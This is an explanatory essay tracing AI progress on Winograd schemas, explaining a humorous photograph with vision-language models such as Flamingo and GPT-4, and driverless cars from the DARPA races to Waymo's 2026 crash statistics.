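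The only contest took place in 2016 at IJCAI, a major AI conference. Nuance, the company behind the Dragon dictation software, had offered $25,000 for a program that came close to human accuracy. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield, 2023) puts that accuracy at 92% to 96%. Because schemas were scarce, the first round used sixty passages with ambiguous pronouns from books and other published texts, which were easier to collect because they didn't have to come in near-identical pairs as schemas do.

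Six programs entered. The best, by Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China, scored 58%, or 35 correct answers out of sixty. If all six programs had guessed, at least one would have done that well about half the time. The organisers awarded no prizes and never held the second round, according to NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the contest's web page. Nuance withdrew the prize in 2018.

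Most entrants had given their programs the specific facts needed for the published examples, and these programs did no better than chance on new ones. A later program by Arpit Sharma also depended on people. It solved 84.2% of the schemas when Sharma analysed the sentences and supplied the background knowledge by hand, but fewer than half when software did the analysis. Bar-Hillel had already objected in 1960 that nobody could write down everything a machine would need to know.

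### Putting each noun in the pronoun's place

The method that worked uses a language model's existing ability to calculate how likely a sentence is. The program replaces the pronoun with each noun in turn and chooses the version with the higher probability.

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. The two versions of the trophy sentence are identical up to "because the", so only the rest of the sentence can make a difference. Here is how the calculation might go, with invented numbers and treating "is too" as equally likely in every version:

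| The sentence ends "because the ..." | Probability of the noun | Probability of the last word | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| trophy is too large | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.0012 |
| suitcase is too large | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| trophy is too small | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| suitcase is too small | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.0040 |

The program picks the trophy for "large" and the suitcase for "small", so it gets both versions of the sentence right, even though the model assigns "suitcase" a higher probability than "trophy" in each. If the model had assigned "suitcase" ten times the probability of "trophy", the program would have picked the suitcase both times. Comparing only the probabilities of the words after the noun avoids that problem.

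The model has no built-in facts about sizes or containers, so it assigns the right probabilities to the last words only if it has learned from its training text what people tend to write about things that don't fit.

The next step was to train the model further on similar sentences with known answers, adjusting its weights so that the correct noun became more probable. These are some of the results on the 273 sentences that Kocijan and colleagues list:

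| Date | System | Further training on similar sentences | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hand-written rules and web searches | No | 57.1% |
| 2018 | A language model built for the task | No | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | No | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT | Yes | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa | Yes | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | No | 88.3% |

Google's BERT learns by filling in missing words, so it can compare how well each of the two nouns fits in place of the pronoun. Without further training, another team's version of BERT scored 60.3%. Vid Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5% by training BERT on sentences generated from Wikipedia and a set of easier pronoun questions. RoBERTa, Facebook's improved version of BERT, was trained on a much larger set of practice questions.

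People scored 92.1% on schemas from this collection in a 2015 study. A later study gave a human score of only 86.5% but did not describe how it got the figure. November 2019 is therefore a reasonable date for when AI roughly matched people, though RoBERTa still scored about two points below the better-documented 2015 figure.

### WinoGrande

RoBERTa's practice questions came from WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 sentences from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers wanted a harder test because programs were approaching human scores on the original schemas without showing much common sense elsewhere. Online workers wrote the sentences, using random topics from the how-to site wikiHow as prompts, and other workers checked them. The researchers then trained many simple classifiers on the sentences and removed the questions that more than 75% of the classifiers got right. They repeated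 this until 12,282 questions were left.

People scored 94% on WinoGrande. RoBERTa scored 79.1%, and by 2021 a system based on Google's T5 language model had reached 91.3%. The harder test had lasted about two years. Because that system scored less than three percentage points below people, WinoGrande is little use for measuring how much the language models of 2025 and 2026 have improved.

The quality of the questions also limits what a higher score would mean. In one, a waiter could not cover round tables with square tablecloths, and the task is to decide whether the tables or the tablecloths were square, which the sentence already states. Another, about choosing a knife over a gun for a duel, is hard even for people to follow.

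### A forecast with a two-year limit

In 2017 one AI researcher made an unusually precise forecast about Winograd schemas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, tells the story in an essay announced in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017). He was in the audience when a panel of leading researchers mostly agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years.

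After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One named unloading a dishwasher. The other named Winograd schemas, saying that recent results were between 50% and 60% and that no technique would reach 80% or 90% within two years.

The essay doesn't name the meeting, but it was almost certainly a conference on AI safety in January 2017. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists Yudkowsky as an attendee and includes a panel on human-level AI on the morning of 7 January. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, whom Yudkowsky remembered being there, was on the panel.

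A second clue supports this date. Yudkowsky mentioned a paper with a score of 70% that could have been submitted no later than 44 days after the conference. Quan Liu and colleagues presented a paper with that score at that year's IJCAI, whose submission deadline was 20 February, 44 days after 7 January.

On that dating, the two years ended on 7 January 2019. The best score in 2018 on the 273 sentences was 63.7%, so the forecast was correct. It would have been wrong with a limit of three years. RoBERTa reached 89.0% on a related set of schemas in June 2019, five months after the deadline, and 90.1% on the 273 sentences in November.

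In October 2017, Yudkowsky thought the 70% result might already be making the forecaster nervous. But Kocijan and colleagues list it as a score on a modified version of the schema set, and such versions were usually hand-picked subsets. Another of Liu's 2017 programs scored only 52.8% on the full set. The forecaster had judged the methods of the time well, and the scores gave little warning of the jump in 2019.

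### Shortcuts and leaked answers

Trichelair and colleagues found that 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved by word association, which the rules for writing schemas were meant to prevent. In one, a tree falls through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. People talk about repairing roofs much more often than repairing trees, so the word "repaired" suggests that "it" is the roof.

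These 37 questions can't explain the high scores. A program that got all of them right and guessed the rest would score about 57% on average. In November 2019, RoBERTa got 246 of the 273 questions right. Even if those included all 37, it answered 209 of the other 236 correctly, or 89%.

Less obvious clues may have helped models more. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues attributed much of the apparent progress to lax scoring, clues that remained in the sentences and leakage from training data. When they corrected for these problems, existing language models scored significantly lower.

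A stricter scoring method gives credit only when a program gets both twins right. A program that always picks the same noun gets half the sentences right but none of the pairs, and one that guesses gets a quarter of the pairs. If every sentence has a twin, a program that gets 90.1% of sentences right gets between 80% and 90% of pairs right, depending on whether its mistakes fall in different pairs or the same ones. At 72.5%, the range is 45% to 72.5%. Pair scoring could therefore lower the early 2019 results a lot, but it could lower the November result by only about ten points at most. It is less useful for WinoGrande, because the filter often removed only one twin, leaving 56% of the remaining questions without one.

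Contamination is another possible explanation, since the original schemas and their answers were on a public web page. But leaked test answers can't explain RoBERTa's score of 89.0% on a related set in June 2019, because that set's 145 test sentences came from an unreleased collection.

The RoBERTa system of November 2019 scored 85.6% on the unreleased sentences, compared with 90.1% on the public ones. People found the unreleased sentences no harder, scoring 96.1%. The public answers may therefore have helped the system a little, though with so few questions the 4.5-point gap could also be chance.

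Scores also depended on the form of the question, so they could understate a program's ability as well as overstate it. GLUE, a set of language benchmarks released in 2018, used a rewritten version of the schemas in which a program had to judge whether a statement such as "The demonstrators feared violence" followed from the sentence. Systems based on BERT did no better on this version than always giving the most common answer. When Kocijan's team turned the task back into a choice between two nouns, BERT with further training reached 74.7%.

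### What its creators concluded

Davis and Morgenstern, two of the three people who wrote the 2012 paper, also helped report the challenge's defeat ten years later. Kocijan and colleagues accept that programs had largely overcome the challenge. They conclude that the test was easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but did not adequately test common sense.

They say their main mistake was to assume that a machine would have to solve the problem the way people seem to. People know that a large object won't fit into a small container, and they can use that fact to read a story, pack a suitcase or plan how to load a van. A model trained to choose between two nouns might use it only for that task. Other researchers found that systems that solved the schemas often failed to pick out the correct explanation for an answer.

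The schemas also covered only a small part of common sense. Just one involved reasoning about what people know of one another's beliefs. None dealt with ethical choices, and hardly any with crafts or farming.

Several people had warned about this, including Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote to Davis on 5 February 2011 that the challenge would produce "new and ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without solving the problem of understanding. He thought Winograd's sentence was a great example, but of only one type among thousands. He predicted that a prize would attract clever engineers to that one type and nobody to the deeper problem.

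Two months later Ed Hovy, a language researcher, told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the BERT system. In 2013 Charles Ortiz and others suggested making programs explain their answers. The organisers decided against it because they had no clear way to mark the explanations.

Hofstadter was right that programs would pass without settling whether they understood language, but less right about how they would pass. Tricks designed for the schemas mostly failed, and the successful programs used general-purpose language models built by other researchers. GPT-3 scored 88.3% without further training on pronoun questions. Elazar's criticisms applied only to models with such training, so they don't explain that result, although the public answers could have been in GPT-3's training data.

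Davis and Morgenstern's later verdict had a basis in their 2012 paper, although it could look like changing the rules after losing. They had said there that they would accept a statistical solution, but they also wrote that programs using statistics alone, without knowledge or anything like reasoning, would not be "conforming to the spirit of the test". The best evidence for their verdict is RoBERTa, which came within a few points of people on the schemas in 2019 but could not hold a conversation or follow ordinary instructions.

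### Broader tests since then

In 2022, Kocijan and colleagues also wrote that there was little evidence that language models could reason consistently well with common sense. They proposed harder tests, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. People now use language models for both tasks every day.

Translation is a useful check because it often requires a program to resolve a pronoun without being asked to. If a gardener uses a shovel more than a rake because "it" was poorly made, a German translator has to choose between "er" for the rake and "sie" for the shovel. In 2021 researchers found that translation systems often got sentences like this wrong. By 2025 the best system matched human translators in most of the language pairs tested at WMT, though gender still caused trouble in some languages. The WMT scores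 don't show how many pronouns the system got right.

The CAPTCHA benchmark of June 2026 is closer to the second proposal, because the models had to work out what to do on a web page and then do it. The best of them solved most puzzles on plain pages but did much worse on harder versions.

These results are good evidence that later models can use knowledge in many settings, and they suggest the doubts of 2022 were too strong. They don't make the original test a better measure of common sense, because RoBERTa had already passed it without these abilities. A high score was more useful as an early sign of what language models might learn to do. Oren Etzioni, who was on the 2017 panel, has listed tests like Winograd schemas among the warning signs of human-level AI, according to the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni*.

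Common-sense mistakes still occur, as in the 2026 translation that turned a workshop for metal files into a brush factory. A test made only of pronoun questions would have missed that error, because every pronoun in the article could have been right.

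## Explaining why a photograph is funny

Solving a Winograd schema takes one or two everyday facts, but explaining why the photograph in Andrej Karpathy's blog post of October 2012 is funny takes many more. The White House photographer Pete Souza took it on 9 August 2010. It shows Marvin Nicholson, President Obama's trip director, weighing himself in a locker room at the University of Texas while Obama jokingly puts a toe on the scale (Eversberg, 2024, *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"*). People in the background are laughing.

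### Ten inferences and two explanations

Karpathy (2012), in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, listed what a viewer works out in the half second before laughing:

1. These are people in a hallway.
2. There are three mirrors, so some of the people are reflections.
3. One of the men is Obama, although his face takes up only a few pixels.
4. Another man is standing on a scale. The scale itself is barely visible, but his pose gives it away.
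5. Obama's foot is on top of the scale, a fact about the room rather than about the flat picture.
6. Pressing on a scale makes it show too high a weight.
7. The man can't see Obama doing this and probably can't feel it.
8. People are self-conscious about their weight, so in a few seconds the number will confuse him.
9. The people at the back find his coming confusion funny.
10. It is funnier still because presidents don't usually do this.

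Karpathy's first item is slightly wrong, because it describes a locker room as a hallway. A program graded strictly against his list would lose a point for correctly identifying the locker room.

Karpathy concluded in the post that AI was "very, very far" from such understanding. He gave no date, but later events could test his two reasons. He thought crucial pieces were missing, although some people argued that a clever learning algorithm needed only more images, video and perhaps text. He also thought that finding the right training data in the right form, such as data on how a scale works, would be as hard as making the inferences.

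The other reason was that, to interpret scenes as people do, a machine might need a body and years of experience interacting with the world. It would also need a learning method that Karpathy could "barely even imagine". Karpathy hedged this claim with "may", but also called the conclusion "seemingly inescapable".

The standard tests of the time required much less. For ImageNet, a program only had to name what was in a picture. Another contest, Pascal VOC, also required it to draw a box around each object. A program could have labelled the scale in Souza's photograph and drawn the box perfectly, yet been no closer to understanding the joke.

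### What the bird comic was about

The 2014 xkcd comic, in which checking a photo for a bird takes a research team and five years, is also about a simpler task than Karpathy's. According to its caption, programmers can struggle to explain which tasks are simple and which are nearly hopeless. The customer has no way of knowing that checking where a photo was taken needs only a map and the photo's GPS coordinates, while checking it for a bird had occupied researchers for decades. According to the comic's hover text, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave undergraduates a summer in the 1960s to make a computer identify objects in a scene.

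The comic used birds as an example, but Flickr showed a few weeks later that the example was outdated. Flickr's network reduced each photo to a short list of numbers and passed the list to separate yes-or-no classifiers, one for each kind of object or scene, including birds. Willison noted in 2024 that the comic's main point still applies.

More classifiers of this type would not have solved Karpathy's problem. Separate classifiers could detect a man, a mirror and a scale, but the joke depends on whose foot is on the scale and who knows about it.

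### From labels to sentences

Within months, around the end of 2014, groups at Microsoft, Google, Baidu, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto published programs that wrote captions for photographs, according to FastML's *what you wanted to know about ai*. Karpathy was in the Stanford group and released the code for his version.

These programs joined two networks. The first turned the image into numbers, and the second used the numbers to write a sentence one word at a time. By 2016 Karpathy, Justin Johnson and Fei-Fei Li had a system that described many regions of a photo in about a quarter of a second. They tested it on 94,000 images with 4.1 million captions, each describing one region.

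"A man in a suit stands on a scale" would be an accurate caption for Souza's photograph, but it misses the joke. To explain the joke, a program would need knowledge of scales, presidents and embarrassment that isn't in the pixels. By 2020, language models had learned more about such things than any other programs.

### How Flamingo joined pictures and text

In April 2022 DeepMind introduced Flamingo, a model that could answer questions about images. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind built the model from two networks trained separately.

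The image network learned by matching pictures with text. It turned each picture into a list of numbers, a companion network did the same for each text, and the training made the lists similar for pairs that belonged together. If s(i, j) is the similarity between text i and picture j, the probability of choosing the right picture for text i is

exp(β·s(i, i)) / Σⱼ exp(β·s(i, j)),

where the sum covers every picture in the batch and β is a learned number that sets how much differences in similarity matter. Suppose there are three pictures, and β times the similarity is 4 for the right one and 2 and 1 for the others. The probability is then 84%, and training pushes it higher. It does the same in the other direction, choosing a text for each picture. The real batches had 16,384 pairs, so the network had to notice fairly small differences.

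The other network was Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights. Alayrac and colleagues left both networks unchanged and trained only the parts that connected them, about an eighth of the combined model's 80 billion weights. One part condensed each picture into 64 lists of numbers. New layers inside the language model then used those lists to help predict each word, through attention, the step that lets a translation network use the original sentence as it translates.

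Adding untrained layers to a working language model would normally ruin its output. To prevent this, the researchers multiplied the output of each new layer by tanh(α), where α started at zero. Since tanh(0) is zero, the picture had no influence at first, and the model wrote exactly what Chinchilla would have written. As training changed α, the picture began to affect what the model wrote.

The training material came from the web: 43 million pages with their images in place, about 2.1 billion captioned images and 27 million short videos. The model learned to predict the text that went with them. This is close to the approach Karpathy had doubted in 2012, which also involved images, video and "maybe text".

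Karpathy was partly right about the form of the data, though. A small image network scored 40.8% on ImageNet when trained on 312 million images with longer and better descriptions, compared with 35.2% when trained on 1.8 billion images with shorter and worse ones. The quality of the language model's training text also mattered. A small version of Flamingo's overall score fell from 70.7 to 62.8 when it used a language model trained on less carefully filtered text.

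### Flamingo's attempt at the photograph

On 6 May 2022 Roman Ring, one of Flamingo's developers, posted a conversation in which the model answered questions about Souza's photograph. Karpathy called the result "not exactly convincing, but cute", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind gives a taste of Google's possible answer to ChatGPT* (2022). Some answers were wrong or imprecise, and the questions gave a lot of guidance. Karpathy couldn't tell whether Flamingo had got the joke, but thought it was "clearly on track to" do so.

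The objection about guidance is serious. Part of the task is noticing that the foot matters, and a user who asks where Obama's foot is has already done that part for the model. Another DeepMind demonstration shows how much hints can help. Given a photo of an old potato press, Flamingo first guessed that it was an ice crusher and reached the right answer only after the user corrected it twice. It could then explain how the press worked.

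The examples that Alayrac and colleagues published give a better idea of which of the ten inferences the model could make, although they use other pictures and the researchers selected them:

| Karpathy's inference | Closest published example |
|---|---|
| 1. The setting | It named the New York street corner shown on a sign |
| 2. Mirrors | None |
| 3. Who the person is | None |
| 4. A man on a scale | It described a video as a dachshund puppy being weighed on a scale |
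| 5. Where the foot is | It described a dog's back legs as bent, with the dog sitting on its haunches |
| 6. How a scale works | It explained that a net was there to keep mosquitoes out of a bed |
| 7. What the man doesn't know | None |
| 8. How he will react | It answered that a person was angry after a dog destroyed a sofa |
| 9. Why the others are laughing | None |
| 10. Presidents don't usually do this | It explained that elephants don't usually travel in the back of a truck |

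The examples cover most of what is visible in Souza's photograph, but not the joke. Almost anyone would be angry about a ruined sofa, so that answer requires only knowing how people typically react. To predict Nicholson's confusion, a viewer has to notice the difference between what Nicholson can see and what the men behind him can see.

Flamingo also made things up. When asked whom a person in a photo was texting, it answered "The driver", although nothing in the picture showed who it was. Such guesses make funny photographs hard to use as a test, because a plausible story about a man on a scale can be mistaken for understanding. Small details were also a problem because the model shrank every picture to fit a square 320 pixels wide. A shoe that took up a fiftieth of the width would have been about six pixels across.

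### Later models

OpenAI gave the clearest early demonstration of a model explaining a joke picture in March 2023, when it announced GPT-4. One of its published examples showed a phone with a bulky, outdated monitor plug in its charging port. Without any leading questions, GPT-4 described the picture panel by panel and explained that the combination was funny because it was absurd. OpenAI chose the example, and the picture came from the web.

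Ordinary use began at about the same time, at least for describing photographs. DeepMind (2022) had hoped that models like Flamingo would lead to "a visual assistant which helps people in everyday life". OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* (2023) reports that from March 2023 the company worked with Be My Eyes, which makes tools for visually impaired people, on an assistant that describes a user's surroundings.

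A newer model might do worse than an older one on one item, identifying the president, for reasons unrelated to vision. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse most requests to identify people in photographs, so a refusal to name Obama would not show that the model failed to recognise him.

A model might understand why a foot on a scale is funny and still misjudge whether the foot is touching it. In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, Ramachandran, Garjani and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose models from several companies on standard vision tasks, such as outlining objects and estimating which parts of a scene are farther away. The models did well for systems not built for these tasks, but worse than specialised programs on all of them. They were notably better at recognising what was in a picture than at working out its geometry, although models that reason at length before answering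 had improved at geometry.

### New pictures

Souza's photograph is no longer a good test, because a recent model that explained it perfectly might be repeating its training data. The caption gives away the joke, Karpathy's post explains it in ten steps, and a Yale lecture by Azerbayev (2023), in *Flamingo*, presents the picture as "Karpathy's challenge".

Even Flamingo may have had this advantage. Alayrac and colleagues removed copies of many benchmark images from its captioned training pictures, but Souza's photograph was not part of a benchmark. They did not remove copies from the web pages used in training. A search of the 185 million images on those pages for pictures from six benchmarks found 1,314 possible copies, 125 of them exact. That small number is reassuring about the benchmarks, but a famous photograph of a president is much more likely than a typical test image to appear on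 a web page.

Hateful Memes, one of Flamingo's benchmarks, avoids most of this problem because researchers made the memes. A program has to combine a picture with the words printed on it to judge whether the meme is hateful. The score is the probability that the program rates a random hateful meme as more hateful than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. Flamingo scored 46.4% with no example memes, 70.0% with 32 examples and 86.6% after further training on the task. The previous record was 84.6%. By 2022, a system could connect words and pictures that it had never seen together, but it needed examples or further training, and the task didn't require it to explain anything.

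Cartoons from The New Yorker come closer to Karpathy's task. The magazine regularly prints a drawing without a caption and asks readers to supply one. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*, by Jack Hessel and colleagues (2023), used this contest to test whether models could match a caption to its cartoon, pick the better of two captions and explain the joke. On matching, the best models given the drawings were about 30 percentage points less accurate than people. GPT-4 wrote its explanations from accurate written descriptions instead of the drawings, but judges still preferred explanations written by people more than two-thirds of the time.

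Progress since then has been clearest in picking the better caption. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) reports 82.4% accuracy, up from an earlier best of 67% and about as good as well-known experts on humour. The gain came from better descriptions of the drawings, explanations written by language models, and training on readers' votes. But a program can learn which captions readers like without being able to explain why they are funny. The cartoons and winning captions are also on the web, so a model may have been trained on them. Drawings published after its training ended would be a stronger test.

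These results don't show when, or whether, AI has matched people at explaining jokes. The GPT-4 comparison is more than three years old, and models have improved a great deal since. Setting a date would require a similar comparison in which current models look at new pictures themselves.

Karpathy's first explanation has nevertheless held up poorly. Nobody had to collect special data on how scales work, because people had already written about them. The idea that a machine needs a body also looks weaker, since GPT-4 explained a joke about plugs without having handled one. That idea may still partly apply to the fifth item on the list, because people learn where things are partly by reaching for them and walking around them, and Ramachandran and colleagues found the models weakest at geometry.

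## Driving through city traffic

A viewer gets the joke in Souza's photograph by working out what each person can see and what he will do next. Drivers do the same at every busy junction, but they have only a second or two, and a mistake can kill someone. In *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Levy and Murnane (2004) used driving to mark the limit of what computers could take over. They argued that the jobs most at risk were those that programmers could reduce to rules.

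Levy and Murnane gave a truck driver's left turn across oncoming traffic as one example of a task that resists rules. The driver faces oncoming cars, traffic lights, shopfronts, billboards, trees and a traffic policeman, and has to judge which matter. Levy and Murnane found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would reproduce this.

Part of the rule for turning across oncoming traffic is easy to write. If the turn takes six seconds and the oncoming cars are doing 30 miles an hour, the nearest one has to be at least 80 metres away. But that rule fails when an oncoming driver slows down to let a truck turn, when a pedestrian steps into the side street, or when a policeman waves everyone through a red light. Each exception needs another rule, and drivers can't list all the exceptions they would recognise.

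The philosopher Michael Polanyi described this problem in 1966. He wrote that we "can know more than we can tell", and that a driver's skill "cannot be replaced by a thorough schooling in the theory of the motorcar". David Autor named the problem after him in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). Autor, Levy and Murnane had made a similar argument in 2003, when they classed driving through city traffic as a task that computers could not easily take over.

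Within a decade, other economists were citing the left turn as a warning against underestimating machines, including Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee in *Race Against the Machine* (2011) and Carl Frey and Michael Osborne in *The Future of Employment* (2013). Susskind, an Oxford economist, later listed the 2003 paper among the cases in which economists had set the limits of automation too low.

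In 2014, Autor accepted that programmers could get round Polanyi's problem by building machines that learn from examples, but still thought that tasks requiring adaptability and common sense were immensely hard to automate. According to a summary published by IEET, a technology think tank, he also argued that Google's car really drove on maps the company had prepared in advance, rather than on roads, so it had a much simpler problem than a human driver does.

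### From seven miles to 140,000

Three races held by the Pentagon agency DARPA quickly made the example outdated. The vehicles had nobody on board and no remote control.

| Date | Course | Finalists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | None finished, and the best covered just over 7 miles |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | Five finished, and Stanford University won in just under 7 hours |
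| November 2007 | About 60 miles of streets on a closed air base | 11 | Six finished, and Carnegie Mellon University won |

In the 2007 race, the Urban Challenge, the vehicles had to obey California's traffic laws among other robots and cars driven by professionals. One qualifying test required them to turn left through gaps in oncoming traffic, almost exactly the example Levy and Murnane had used in their book three years earlier.

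The winning car's software consisted largely of hand-written rules. Lasers and radar measured each object's distance and speed, so the car didn't need to interpret a mass of images. DARPA had also left pedestrians and traffic lights out of the course. Levy and Murnane had made an exception for "highly structured situations", and the air base arguably was one.

In October 2010 Google announced that its self-driving cars had covered more than 140,000 miles on public roads in California, including San Francisco's streets. The project's leader, Sebastian Thrun, had led Stanford's winning team in 2005. A trained driver sat behind the wheel throughout, and The New York Times reported that the cars had driven only 1,000 miles without any human intervention. Even so, this first demonstration came much sooner than readers of the 2004 book would have expected.

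### Promises made between 2012 and 2017

After such fast progress, many people in the industry assumed the rest would take only a few more years. Sergey Brin of Google said in September 2012 that you could "count on one hand" the years until ordinary people could use the cars. Chris Urmson, who by then ran Google's project, said in 2015 that his eleven-year-old son could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure he wouldn't need one. Carmakers and ride-hailing companies made similar promises.

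| Who | When | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | September 2012 | Ordinary people can use driverless cars within five years | Google's car project, by then a separate company called Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
| Carlos Ghosn, Nissan | August 2013 | Several affordable self-driving models by 2020 | In 2020 Nissan's cars still needed an attentive driver |
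| Mark Fields, Ford | August 2016 | A ride-hailing car with no steering wheel in 2021 | Ford never launched it, and its driverless partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the deadline |

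Brin's forecast was the most accurate of the five, but what he predicted came about three years late in one group of suburbs and later everywhere else. The other four forecasts failed outright. Not everyone in robotics was as optimistic. In January 2018, Rodney Brooks published predictions with specific dates that assumed much slower progress.

Many of the companies testing self-driving cars gave up. According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies have permits to test the cars with a driver on board, down from a peak of 58.

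### Why the last part took so long

Driving requires far greater reliability than transcribing speech, where a program with a 5% error rate is about as good as a person. A car that handled 99.99% of miles correctly would still make a mistake every 10,000 miles, or about once a year for a typical American car. Human drivers in the cities covered by Waymo's safety data have a crash with a serious injury or death only about once every 4.8 million miles.

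Most of the situations that could cause such a crash are rare, but there are many kinds. Suppose there are a thousand, and each occurs once in a million miles. A car will meet one of them every thousand miles on average, but a test of 140,000 miles will miss most of the thousand kinds, and engineers can't fix the ones they haven't imagined.

In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the program discarded her earlier positions and so failed to predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for jaywalking pedestrians. The human operator, who was supposed to take over, was looking at a phone.

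Five years later in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most crashes, and few people would have thought to test for this one. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

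Even a company whose cars are already safe enough needs a lot of driving to prove it. If a driver averages r serious crashes per million miles, the chance of having none in m million miles is e^(−rm). To show that a car is at least as safe as a human driver, a company has to drive far enough that a car with the human rate would have only a small chance, say 5%, of a clean record:

e^(−0.21m) = 0.05, so m = 3.0 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 14

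A self-driving car would have to travel about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it is safer than the average human driver. With one serious crash, the distance rises to about 23 million miles, and with three it rises to 37 million. By the same calculation, a person with the average human crash rate has a 97% chance of driving the 140,000 miles of Google's 2010 tests without a serious crash. Those tests were therefore almost no evidence of safety, even leaving aside the human drivers on board.

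Waymo (2023) reported in February that its cars had driven their first million miles with nobody behind the wheel and had been in two collisions serious enough for a police report. An average human driver has an 81% chance of covering that distance without a serious crash. The company passed 14 million driverless miles in early 2024, more than thirteen years after Google's announcement.

Deaths are rarer still, and Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, did the same calculation for them in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without one to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. The calculation also assumes that the software stays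 the same, but companies update it often, and an update can introduce new mistakes.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with those expected of average human drivers over the same distance, whoever was at fault:

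| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% fewer |
| Any airbag opened | about 437 | about 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% fewer |
| Any injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Any injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |

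Three serious crashes in 37 million miles would be enough to show a rate below the human one, and the actual figure was three in 271 million. The intersection figures come closest to measuring performance on Levy and Murnane's left turn, and they show one of the largest improvements. Waymo's advantage is smaller in rear-end crashes, which makes sense because a careful driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

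Waymo produced the comparison itself. It also produced an earlier, peer-reviewed one, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. But the crash data come from reports that federal regulators require, and Waymo publishes a list of them so that others can repeat the analysis.

The human baseline is less certain. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. Waymo makes no such adjustment to the figures for serious injuries and airbags. It also uses a statistical model to adjust the baseline for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

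The average human driver is also a weak benchmark in some ways, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and people in old cars with worse brakes. An alert, sober driver in a new car would have fewer crashes, though nobody has shown that these factors would account for a twentyfold difference.

The comparison can't yet show whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo's total is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of vehicles, including an empty Waymo, at a San Francisco junction and killed a man in another car. The Waymo wasn't at fault, but the crash still counts because human crash statistics also include blameless drivers.

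2025 is a reasonable date for parity on ordinary streets in these cities, since Waymo had by then driven enough miles to compare its serious crashes with those of human drivers. The first demonstration came in 2007 on a closed course, or in 2010 on public roads with a driver on board. Ordinary use began in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, but most people in the world still can't order a driverless car.

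### The service in late 2026

Waymo was operating in 15 American cities at the end of October 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). It gave 15 million rides in 2025, about 0.1% of the 13.5 billion trips, including deliveries, that EVMagz reports for Uber. Waymo's paid rides grew from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in March 2026 (Oh, *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*).

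Waymo's forecasts still look optimistic. Waymo (2025) said it was on course for a million rides a week by the end of 2026. In September its California service, which covers two of its largest markets, provided about 357,000 rides a week, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several other businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter.

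Other companies offer rides too. Baidu reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in China in October 2025. Tesla runs a paid service in Austin but, according to EVMagz, did not have the permits to operate driverless cars in California.

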